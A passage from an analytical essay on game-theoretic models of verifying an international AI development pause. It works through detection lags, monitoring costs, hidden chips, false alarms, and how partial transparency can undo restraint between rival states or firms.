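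Warnings could also draw attention to the prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a widespread American belief that a race is already under way, and quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to develop it, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, which is some evidence to the contrary, but a company's plan is not necessarily government policy. If the Chinese government is still undecided, American officials who tell it that superintelligence could overpower any army and might escape control would give it a reason to race as well as a reason to stop, and it might believe only the claim about military power.

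## How quickly a breach must be detected, and what detection costs

In the prisoners' dilemma described earlier, each country gains 0.7 by secretly breaking a pause, so each needs a way to check whether the other is keeping to it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on this. Two economic models from 2026 calculate how quickly a government must detect a breach, how likely it must be to detect one at all, and how much it should be willing to pay for detection.

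### When a rival always finds out, but late

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is below 1. A disaster can happen only if at least one firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

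The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing exactly as fast as safety research does. If each could see the other's progress immediately, threatening to race for ever if the other sped up might be enough to keep both pacing. But suppose a new model stays hidden for a fixed time, *L*, until its developer deploys it. A firm that speeds up then builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but it cannot close the gap because neither firm can exceed the maximum speed.

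Whether pacing can survive this lag depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research:

- If the danger is low, pacing fails however short the lag is. Each firm would rather race even if its rival joined in at once.
- If the danger is moderate, pacing can hold as long as the lag is below a certain maximum.
- If the danger is high, pacing can hold whatever the lag. A firm would gain nothing by speeding up even if its rival never found out.

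Seeing a rival's compliance quickly therefore matters only when the danger is moderate. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows. If letting capability get ahead of safety research brings a constant risk of disaster, *h*, per unit of time, the danger is moderate when *h* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. If the risk instead rises as capability gets further ahead, Fudenberg and Koh's result does not settle some cases near the top of this range.

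### The maximum lag in numbers

Suppose *α* is 1, *β* is 0.6, *g* is 0.5, and each firm discounts future profits at a rate of 0.5. If both firms pace themselves, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, so pacing is worth 1/(0.5 − 0.2) = 3.33 times the current rate of profit. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 0.4, but a disaster that would end them occurs at a rate of *h*. Racing is then worth 1/(0.5 − 0.4 + *h*) times the current rate of profit, which is 2.5 times when *h* is 0.3.

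A firm that secretly speeds up does better than in an open race, because its rival is still going slowly. Its profits grow at 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 until the rival notices, and at 0.4 after that. When *h* is 0.3, this is worth

(1 − exp(−0.1*L*))/0.1 + exp(−0.1*L*)/0.4,

where the two terms cover the time before and after the rival notices. With a lag of 1, the total is 0.95 + 2.26 = 3.21. That is less than the 3.33 from pacing, so neither firm speeds up. With a lag of 2, the total is 3.86, and each firm would speed up if it expected the other to keep pacing. The two choices are equally good at a lag of 1.18.

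| Danger, *h* | Chance of disaster within one unit of time | Maximum lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | Pacing never holds |
| 0.2 | 18% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 1.18 |
| 0.4 | 33% | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 39% | No limit |

The model's unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to multiply its profit by about 2.7 while its rival stands still. If that is a year, a rival facing a danger of 0.3 has 14 months to notice a breach. If everything in the model happened four times as fast, it would have three and a half months.

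Firms can tolerate a longer lag if safety research is faster or if they care more about the future. At a danger of 0.3, raising the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the maximum lag from 1.18 to 2.78. Raising the discount rate from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes the firms less patient, shortens it to 0.91.

These figures could be too strict for governments, because the firms in the model count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. But in the model, a hidden system earns nothing until its owner deploys it and the rival sees it. A state might use a secret system long before anyone else knew about it, for instance to design weapons or break into foreign networks. The maximum lag would then be shorter, because the state would benefit from the breach before it became visible.

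Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms let outside evaluators, such as the AI-testing organisation METR, work inside the company and track its undeployed models. Two rival firms could both benefit from this, because each has less reason to commit a breach if the other would learn of it sooner.

### Where the payoffs come from

Inspectors might also miss a breach altogether. Gan considers two countries that agree to pause frontier AI for 36 months, with inspectors who may or may not discover a breach in time. The payoffs are the ones from the earlier prisoners' dilemma, and they follow from a few assumptions:

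- Surviving is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control over what happens next is worth another 4.
- If both countries pause or both race, each expects half of that control. A country whose breakout goes unanswered gets all of it.
- The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance.
- Developing AI costs a country 0.8, and pausing costs it 0.2.

| What happens | Chance of survival × value, minus cost | Payoff |
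|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The country breaks out unanswered | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing. Of this, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the money saved on development. Neither country would spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because it would then be better off racing.

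Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and these values affect the result a good deal. In the next calculation, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a breach. A government that cares more about dominating its rival needs a stronger deterrent, so the figure would rise to 44% if control were worth 6 instead of 4, and fall to 21% if it were worth 3.

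### How much monitoring deters a breach

A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 1.0 if inspectors report it in time for the other country to restart, and 3.2 if they do not. If the probability of timely detection is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is worth more only when *q* is below about 32%.

Inspectors therefore don't need near-complete awareness to deter a breach. Under these conditions, a country that cheats has about a two-in-three chance of gaining 0.7 and a one-in-three chance of losing 1.5, and that risk is just large enough to make cheating pointless.

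In Gan's model, inspectors have the same chance of discovering a continuing breach every month. If they make an average of *m* findings a month and the response window is *w* months, their chance of discovering the breach in time is 1 − exp(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months.

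Inspectors who take 31 months on average to detect a breach can still deter one that succeeds in 12, because their timing is unpredictable and a cheat always runs some risk of early discovery. If they always took exactly 13 months, a country could be sure that its breach would succeed before they detected it, and inspections would deter nobody. This favours surprise inspections over a fixed timetable.

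Deterring a breach is also easier than preventing one. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than inspectors assumed, would still succeed 68% of the time.

### What monitoring costs

In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly rate of findings, and the least monitoring that deters a breach at the start costs 0.86. That leaves each country with 2.5 − 0.86 = 1.64 from the pause, which is more than the 1.0 it would get from a race.

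Neither country will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5, so the most they will both agree to is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Deterring a breach takes at least 0.383/*w* findings a month, where *w* is the response window in months. The two limits are equal when *w* is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breach would cost more than the pause is worth.

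At this price, a 90% chance of timely detection would cost each country about 5.2 at the start, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Both countries would pay for a chance of at most about 49%.

### Why the response window shrinks

The response window in this example is the time a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped, minus any time the leader needs to restart. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress has come from copying the leader.

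To see why, suppose the follower is 100 units behind the leader and gains 16.7 units a month while both are racing, which makes it six months behind. Its own research adds 3.3 of those units, and copying adds the other 13.3 by closing 13.3% of the gap each month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less to copy. When it is 50 units behind, copying adds only 6.7 units a month. The follower therefore needs about 12 months to close the whole gap, twice its original lag.

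During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months and its research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks the pause later therefore catches up faster, although the visible gap in capability has not changed. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower breaks the pause at the start, 8.61 months if it does so after a year, and 5.74 months after two years.

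| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Each country's payoff after paying | Best chance of detection both would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | 49% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 38% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | 33% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 27% |

The pause cannot hold after month 18.9, when the time allowed for detecting a breach falls to a critical window of 6.89 months. By month 24, the countries could still deter a breach, but each would rather race than pay for the monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and the pause could hold until month 31.8. The model does not apply after that month, because a secret programme that started later could not catch up before the pause's scheduled end. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries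 would not agree to a pause.

Detection that is fast enough when countries sign a treaty may be too slow a year later. If a breach began at signing, a government could learn of it after ten months and still respond in time. If the breach began at month 12, ten months would be too long, because the follower would overtake the leader in less than nine.

Slow decisions also use up the time available to respond. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme after learning of a breach, the last month in which the pause can hold falls from 18.9 to 14.8, and if it needs two months, to 10.9. Governments could gain time by agreeing in advance what they would do if inspectors reported a breach.

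This schedule would be a problem for Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times the 18.9 months. Gan suggests that countries could extend a pause by also agreeing to do the same amount of safety research and letting inspectors check it. This agreement makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so each country has less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. In the example, it extends the pause to month 25.5.

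### Should a pause limit chips as well?

The window shrinks only because the countries keep adding computing power, so a treaty that also stopped them from adding chips would keep it from shrinking. Gan treats that growth as given. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the pause could hold only until month 10.9.

The AI Futures Project's *additional research for plan a* (2026) mentions a criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson, who compares the idle computing power in Plan A to dry tinder because governments could quickly redirect it to building stronger AI if the agreement collapsed. A version of the plan that mainly limited chips might avoid this risk and be easier to enforce.

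According to a reply in the comments below the post, one reason to let the number of chips grow is that better algorithms can leak to a secret project, but computing power cannot. If countries make progress by adding chips in registered data centres instead of by inventing better algorithms, a secret project has less to steal and falls further behind.

More chips in registered data centres make a small secret project less threatening, but they also increase the danger if a government puts those data centres to forbidden use. Which effect matters more depends partly on how well inspectors can find hidden chips.

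### Rivals of similar strength

More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it would need 4.4 months to close a six-month gap at the start of the pause, 2.4 months after a year, and 1.2 months after two years. Because the window is already shorter than 6.89 months at the start, the countries would not agree to a pause unless monitoring became cheaper. If it cost half as much, they could start one.

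If the two countries are level, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. A pause can then hold only if a small lead is not worth much. It can hold until month 12.4 if a country needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, but it cannot hold at all if six months would be enough.

A government has to know something about its rival's strength before it can judge whether inspections will be good enough. The same inspection scheme might be adequate against a rival that depends on copying and hopeless against one that does not, even if both are six months behind. If a government learned that its rival had more chips than expected, it would lower its estimate of the time available to detect a breach, and might reject a treaty it had been willing to sign.

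Gan's main example, however, may exaggerate how much a follower gains by cheating, because it counts overtaking the paused leader as decisive even if the follower's lead is temporary. In the underlying simulation, if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits until the pause ends, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, so the breach would not be decisive if only finishing first mattered.

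### When nobody wants to restart

Detection deters a breach only if the other country would respond. In the example it would, because restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, but that assumes the race is reasonably survivable.

The simulation Gan uses to calculate catch-up times gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The payoff formula then values a race at 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. Waiting is worth more, however likely the rival's programme is to cause a catastrophe, so the compliant country would do nothing. Its rival would know this, so even perfect inspections would not deter a breach.

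Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the time available to respond to a breach is too short. Under these conditions, a pause can be sustained only between those two points, which makes it hard to see how it would last through the first six months.

A much less dangerous race does not help either. If a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart it is believable from the beginning, but there is less to gain from a pause. The pause would collapse almost immediately at the original cost of monitoring, and would last until month 5.3 at half that cost.

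Greater danger always favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the risk depends only on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm that speeds up faces the same risk whether or not its rival does too. Gan assumes that a breakout by one country is less dangerous than a race between two, so cheating can remain attractive even when a race would be nearly suicidal. Governments that want to rely on the threat of a race need to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

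### Can inspectors find a secret programme?

The example assumes that governments can get as many findings as they are willing to pay for. In practice, the chance of discovering a breach depends heavily on where it happens.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into stopping the forbidden use of known chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think inspectors could reliably monitor known chips with cameras, measurements of power use and checks on what the chips are running. As a last resort, inspectors could have a data centre's electricity cut off. With such monitoring, inspectors might discover within days that a government was misusing a registered data centre.

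Finding hidden chips is harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be the first task to become unworkable as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

The AI Futures Project estimates that, if China started a year before a deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, although the team is very uncertain. China would need at least 150 sites to hold that many chips while keeping each site below 10,000.

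*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that inspections become less effective when a developer spreads training over many small clusters. Whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners could still expose such a project. A project with 150 sites would presumably involve many people who might talk.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A on the Effective Altruism Forum, say that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. But during a pause the frontier would not advance, so the covert project would only have to reach it. In Gan's example, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow, and makes the rest of its progress by copying. A secret project near the top of the AI Futures Project's range would be about that size. If it could copy as quickly, it would also catch up in about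 12 months.

That calculation assumes that the project's computing power doubles every six months. If inspectors tracked all new chips, a secret project would probably have only the chips it had hidden before the treaty began. Gan's formulas imply that a project of this size with nothing to copy would need about 20 months if its computing power kept growing and about 39 months if it did not. The second figure is longer than the pause, and starting later would not reduce it.

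Tracking new chips could therefore keep the detection window for secret projects from shrinking, even if inspectors never found the hidden sites. A breakout would still be faster at registered data centres, but inspectors would also be most likely to notice it there.

### False alarms

Gan also assumes that inspectors' findings are always correct. If inspectors sometimes reported a breach that hadn't happened, a government that restarted its programme after every such report could end a pause that both sides were keeping.

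Suppose there is a 25% chance that a false alarm ends the pause, whether or not anyone has cheated. A 32% chance of detecting a real breach is still enough to deter one, because a false alarm would hurt a country that cheated as well as one that complied. But the pause is worth only 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.13 more than a race, so the countries will pay for less monitoring. The critical window rises from 6.89 to about 9.2 months, and the last month in which the pause can hold falls from 18.9 to about 10.

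Governments could check each report before responding, but if that took two months, the pause could last only until month 10.9, even if they never made a mistake. Slower but more reliable inspectors would therefore help only early in a pause, when there is time to spare.

### Is the price realistic?

The cost of monitoring in Gan's example is an assumption, and the equipment might be much cheaper. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware for verifying Plan A would cost single-digit billions and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. In Gan's example, deterrence initially uses up 57% of what each country gains from a pause, rising to nearly all of it by month 18.

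If governments value avoiding a catastrophe at much more than a few billion dollars, money may not be the main obstacle. But extra spending may do little to improve the chance of finding a small hidden site, and the price in the model doesn't account for the secrets inspectors might learn. A country that fears leaking those secrets could reject inspections even if it can easily afford them.

### Racing remains possible

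Both countries may race even with enough monitoring. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm whose rival is racing cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival still gets as far ahead of safety research. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium however long detection takes, even when the danger is high enough to sustain pacing without any detection.

The same is true in Gan's example. Suppose inspectors have a 40% chance of discovering a breach in time. If country A expects country B to pause, A does better by pausing too (2.5) than by racing (2.32). If A expects B to race, A does better by racing (1.0) than by pausing (0.76), because it may discover B's breach too late. Monitoring has turned the prisoners' dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which A pauses only if it thinks B is at least 57% likely to pause.

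At the minimum detection chance of 32%, A would have to be certain that B would comply. At 49%, the most that both countries would pay for at the start, A would need to put the chance of B complying at only a little over a third. Spending more than the minimum on monitoring therefore lets a pause hold despite some doubt about the other side. Both models leave out one source of doubt, the possibility that a rival would never stop whatever its incentives. *Racing to Ruin*, a separate 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, examines that possibility.

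## Why a partial gain in transparency can undo restraint

In the previous section's models, learning of a breach sooner never makes a pause harder to keep. But *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a race in which faster news can prevent a pause that slower news would have allowed. The news here is that a rival has stopped, and each side wants to hear it before stopping itself.

In this model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. As in the pacing model of the previous section, progress by one firm lowers the other's profit, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of a disaster depends only on the more advanced firm, and it stays constant or grows as the technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.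 Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

### When each can see the other stop

Suppose a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 40% a year. The risk of disaster starts at 10% a year and doubles every year, so it reaches 40% after two years. From then on, a firm that kept developing while its rival did not would lose more from the risk than it gained in profit.

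If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither will continue past the two-year mark. The argument works backwards from the last firm still racing:

- If one firm has already stopped, the other will stop at two years, because going on alone is no longer worth the risk.
- If both are still racing at two years, either can stop and be sure that the other will see this and stop too.
- A firm that continued instead could hope for nothing better than a rival that stood still. Even then, continuing would be worth less than stopping, so both firms stop.

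Fudenberg and Koh prove that every equilibrium has a limit of this kind. It comes at the first moment when the proportional gain from advancing, against a rival that is level and not advancing, no longer exceeds the risk of disaster.

Both firms would do better to stop before the limit. If each firm's progress also lowers its rival's profit at a rate of 20% a year, advancing together raises both profits at only 20% a year. They would do best to stop together after one year, when the risk also reaches 20% a year. But if they planned to stop then, each would prefer to continue alone for another year. Perfect transparency prevents the firms from racing for ever but does not get them to stop at the best time.

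### When news of a stop travels slowly

Now suppose that when a firm stops racing, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. The news is never false, but a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

In their main numerical example, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the race has already reached the limit and that the risk is constant. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α* of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate *β* of 0.25. Disaster occurs at a rate *h* of 1, and firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 0.1. If time is measured in years, two racing firms have a 63% chance of disaster within one year.

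News arrives at a rate *ω*, so the average delay is 1/*ω*. The table shows the value of each action as a multiple of a firm's current annual profit, using an average delay of one year where delay matters.

| What happens | Formula | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it hears | (*r* + *ω*)/[*r*(*ω* + *r* + *h* − *α*)] | 6.88 |
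| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it hears | *S* + *ω*(1/*r* − *S*)/(*ω* + *r* + *h* + *β*) | 4.68 |
| Both firms race until there is a disaster | 1/(*r* + *h* − *α* + *β*) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | *S* = 1/(*r* + *h* + *β*) | 0.74 |

Racing forever can be an equilibrium if news is slow enough. A firm that stops alone falls behind and remains exposed to the risk until its rival learns that it has stopped. When *ω* is below *rα*/(*h* − *α* + *β*), this makes stopping first worse than racing. Both firms may then race until disaster, although stopping together is also an equilibrium and is worth far more to each.

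In the example, racing is better than stopping first only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the rival. With an average delay of 15 years, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of hearing about the stop before a disaster, but survival is worth so much that this is just enough to make stopping first as good as racing. Slow news alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to race here.

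Faster news creates a different problem, because each firm would like the other to stop first. With a one-year delay, stopping after the rival is worth 6.88 and stopping first only 4.68. Unless the firms have agreed to stop together, both may hold out in what game theorists call a war of attrition.

Very fast news limits how long the race can continue, because a firm that holds out gains only until it hears that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's formula caps the expected time the race continues past the point where it would have ended under perfect observation. In the example, this cap is about 15 days if news takes a day on average, and about five months if it takes a week. The formula gives no cap if news takes more than about 20 days on average, although the race still ends eventually in every equilibrium as long as the average delay is below 15 years.

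### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop once it heard that the firm itself had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a "crazy" rival that never stops, whatever it hears. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) studied a similar problem in arms control, in which a country receives unreliable evidence of compliance and also does not know how much its partner values the possible outcomes.

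In the new model, trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. A rational firm can show restraint in two ways, which require different amounts of trust.

One side can stop on a date when it expects a rational rival to stop too, but it is tempted to keep going until it hears that the rival has stopped. Waiting gains more than stopping on the date if the rival is crazy, but less if the rival is rational.

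Alternatively, it can stop first and hope its rival follows. This is better than racing only if the rival is likely enough to be rational and will hear of the stop soon enough.

Either way, a firm that stops while a crazy rival carries on gets 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. Fudenberg and Koh state the conditions as odds, meaning the probability that the rival is rational divided by the probability that it is crazy:

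- Stopping together beats waiting when the odds are at least 0.44 divided by (10 − the value of waiting).
- Stopping first beats racing when the odds are at least 0.44 divided by (the value of stopping first − 1.18).

If news takes two years on average, waiting is worth 5.45 with a rational rival, and stopping first is worth 3.24. The required odds are then about 0.096 and 0.21, or probabilities of 8.7% and 17.4%. These divide trust into three zones:

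- **Low trust, below 8.7%.** No rational firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- **Intermediate trust, from 8.7% to 17.4%.** Rational firms may stop together at once, but they may also race for ever. Neither will stop first if it expects the other to keep racing.
- **High trust, above 17.4%.** Two rational firms can no longer be certain to race for ever, because at least one would do better by stopping first.

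Two rational firms can both fail to stop even when trust is high. The chance of this can be as high as the odds needed to stop first divided by the actual odds, with the result squared. At 30% trust this limit is about 24%, and at 50% it is about 4%.

### How faster news can undo a pause

When firms can learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But waiting also becomes more attractive, because a firm spends less time in danger before it learns that its rival has stopped. So as news speeds up, a firm needs less trust in its rival to stop first, but more to stop at the same time.

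Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. The next table averages the payoffs over both types of rival. The columns for stopping together and for waiting assume that a rational rival stops at once, and the other two assume that it will not stop until it hears that the firm has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for the rival to stop | Stop first | Race for ever | What rational firms may do |
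|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 | Both stop at once, or neither ever stops |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Neither ever stops |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 | One stops first and the other follows |

When news of whether a rival has stopped takes three years to arrive, waiting for it is so dangerous that a firm would rather stop on the agreed date. When the news takes one year, each firm prefers to wait, and because both know this, neither expects the other to stop. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both keep racing. When the news takes three months, a firm is willing to stop first.

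At this level of trust, the firms can stop together only if the average delay is at least about 28 months, and stopping first is worthwhile only if the delay is below about seven months. Cutting the delay from three years to one would therefore do harm, unless the firms expected to race anyway, in which case it would change nothing.

The restraint that returns with faster news is also less dependable, because two rational firms might each wait for the other to stop first. With a three-month delay, the chance that they never stop could be as high as 56% in the worst equilibrium. With instant news, it could still be as high as 30%.

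This reversal happens only within a range of trust, roughly 7% to 12% in Fudenberg and Koh's example. With more trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together becomes impossible, so there is no gap between the two. Below about 5%, no amount of transparency gets a firm to stop.

A government that thought its rival was 90% likely to keep racing would probably not be negotiating a pause, but the range depends heavily on how dangerous the race is and how much the firms care about the future. If disaster occurred at a rate of 0.6 a year instead of 1, and firms discounted the future at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the paper's formulas would put the range at about 57% to 70%. At 60% trust, no firm would stop if news took between 13 and 35 months on average. A partial improvement in monitoring could then prevent a pause between firms that have fairly good reason to trust each other.

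### Information that hurts the side that has it

Economists have long known that a player in a strategic interaction can do worse by becoming better informed. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) credit Thomas Schelling with drawing attention to this in 1960, and give a short example in which a defender receives perfect advice from an AI and ends up worse off.

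Two situations, A and B, are equally likely. The defender either guesses which one is real or declines to guess. At the same time, an attacker chooses one of two actions, left or right.

| | Attacker chooses left | Attacker chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guesses correctly** | Defender: 2, attacker: 1 | Defender: 4, attacker: 0 |
| **Defender declines to guess** | Defender: 1, attacker: 0 | Defender: 3, attacker: 1 |
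| **Defender guesses wrongly** | Defender: −10, attacker: 0 | Defender: −10, attacker: 0 |

Without advice, the defender declines to guess because a wrong guess would be so damaging. The attacker expects this and chooses right, which gives the defender a payoff of 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the true situation, the defender guesses correctly. The attacker knows about the AI, so it chooses left, and the defender gets only 2.

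The defender is worse off because the attacker knows that the defender has an adviser. If the attacker did not know, it would still choose right and the defender would get 4. The defender would also avoid the loss if the adviser could make a binding promise never to speak. But once the adviser knows the true situation, it always has a reason to tell the defender, so without a binding promise the attacker would not believe that it would stay silent.

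The firms in the previous table have the same difficulty. With 8.3% trust, both would be better off if news took three years to reach them rather than one, provided each expected the other to stop on the agreed date. But a firm that could get the faster news would want to use it, so its rival would struggle to believe a promise not to.

Mattsson and colleagues also consider public advice. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who doesn't know which it faces launches a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. If an adviser can prove the defender's type, it will always do so when the defender is strong. The attacker therefore treats silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender now gets 3 when it is strong and −10 when it is weak, an average of −3.5. This is the unravelling described earlier for hidden strength, but here it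 leaves the defender worse off on average.

Mattsson and colleagues had to use games in which one side's gain is not always the other's loss to get these results. A race that could end in disaster for both sides is such a game. Their examples show that better information can be harmful, but they chose the payoffs to make that point, so the examples are not evidence of how often this happens between states.

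### Better verification that inspectors use less

In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) analysed agreements that countries can verify only imperfectly. He examined how a change in verification capabilities affects the likelihood of cheating and the use of verification technology. He found several paradoxes, including that the better the technology is, the less often countries will use it.

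The payoffs from the earlier pause example illustrate how this might happen. A country is indifferent between cheating and complying when the chance of being caught in time is about 32%. If an inspection catches a breach 40% of the time, the other country has to inspect in about 80% of periods to reach that figure. If better equipment raises the catch rate to 80%, it has to inspect in only about 40% of periods.

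Cheating can fall even when inspections become less frequent. Suppose an inspection lowers the inspecting country's payoff by 0.1 and catching a breach in time raises it by 0.4. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other country cheats is at least about 63% with the weaker equipment, or about 31% with the better equipment. In this simple game, which is an illustration and not Wittman's own model, the better equipment halves both inspections and cheating. His paradox therefore does not imply that better verification weakens an agreement.

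According to *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, a verification system that gives more ambiguous evidence may be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms than the unambiguous kind American officials wanted for checking Soviet compliance.

Suppose a country cheats 40% of the time, and its inspectors report 60% of breaches but also raise a false alarm in 10% of cases where there is no breach. A report of a breach is then 80% likely to be right. A better system reports 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm in only 5% of cases where there is no breach. If this deters the country and it then cheats only 5% of the time, a report is only 49% likely to be right. The inspectors have become more accurate, but their reports are less conclusive because breaches are now rare. A government that judged the two systems by how conclusive their reports were would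 prefer the less accurate one.

### States can restart

The biggest obstacle to applying *Racing to Ruin* to states is that its firms can never restart once they stop. A government that pauses its AI programme can usually resume it, unless it has destroyed chips or dispersed its researchers.

Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their limit on the race under perfect observation depends on the assumption that firms cannot restart once they stop. If firms could restart, one that stopped could no longer be sure that its rival would stay stopped. Threats to resume could keep a race going beyond the limit. They could also support a pause well before it, because each firm would know that if it broke the pause, the other would race again.

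In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the pacing model from the previous section, firms can change speed at any time, and the threat of doing so can keep them pacing. But these firms also know that their rivals are rational, so the model does not show whether the trap at intermediate trust would disappear if firms could restart.

Stopping first could be less harmful if a firm were able to restart. In the main example, a firm that stops permanently beside a crazy rival loses 0.44. If it could stop for three months and then resume, it would lose only about 0.12, so it would need less trust to justify a trial pause. But learning that a rival had stopped would be less informative, because the rival might start again the following month. Each government would have to keep watching the other instead of waiting for a single piece of news.

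A treaty can also set a date for both sides to stop. In the model, moderately faster news can undermine this kind of restraint. A government might sign but delay its own shutdown until inspectors confirmed the other side's. Negotiators could divide the shutdown into small steps, so that neither side risked much by acting before confirmation. This would resemble a series of trial pauses, although nobody has worked out how it would affect the trust zones.

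The chance that a rival will never stop seems more relevant to states. Even a rational government may refuse to stop if it does not fear a disaster, like some of the governments described earlier. Evidence about the danger might change its mind, but faster news about its rival would not.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which the risk persists after every firm has stopped, as it might if governments kept using powerful systems that they could not fully control. Because stopping cannot remove the existing risk, firms decide whether to stop based on how much more dangerous the technology would become. A severe but constant risk would not end the race. Raising the risk by the same amount at every stage would even prolong it, since firms that may not survive have less future profit to protect.

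They also suggest that stopping first could backfire if the danger depends on both programmes rather than only the leading one. When one firm stops, the other faces less risk and may decide to race for longer. They have not proved this conjecture for their model.

Finally, *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the news is always true. In practice, a government could announce a pause, shut down its best-known data centres and continue at a hidden site. To tell a real pause from a fake one, its rival would need to know what was happening across the whole programme, and the government might be reluctant to reveal that much.

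## What inspection gives away

A government might refuse to open its AI programme to inspectors even if it meant to honour a pause, because the inspectors would also learn things unrelated to the pause. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

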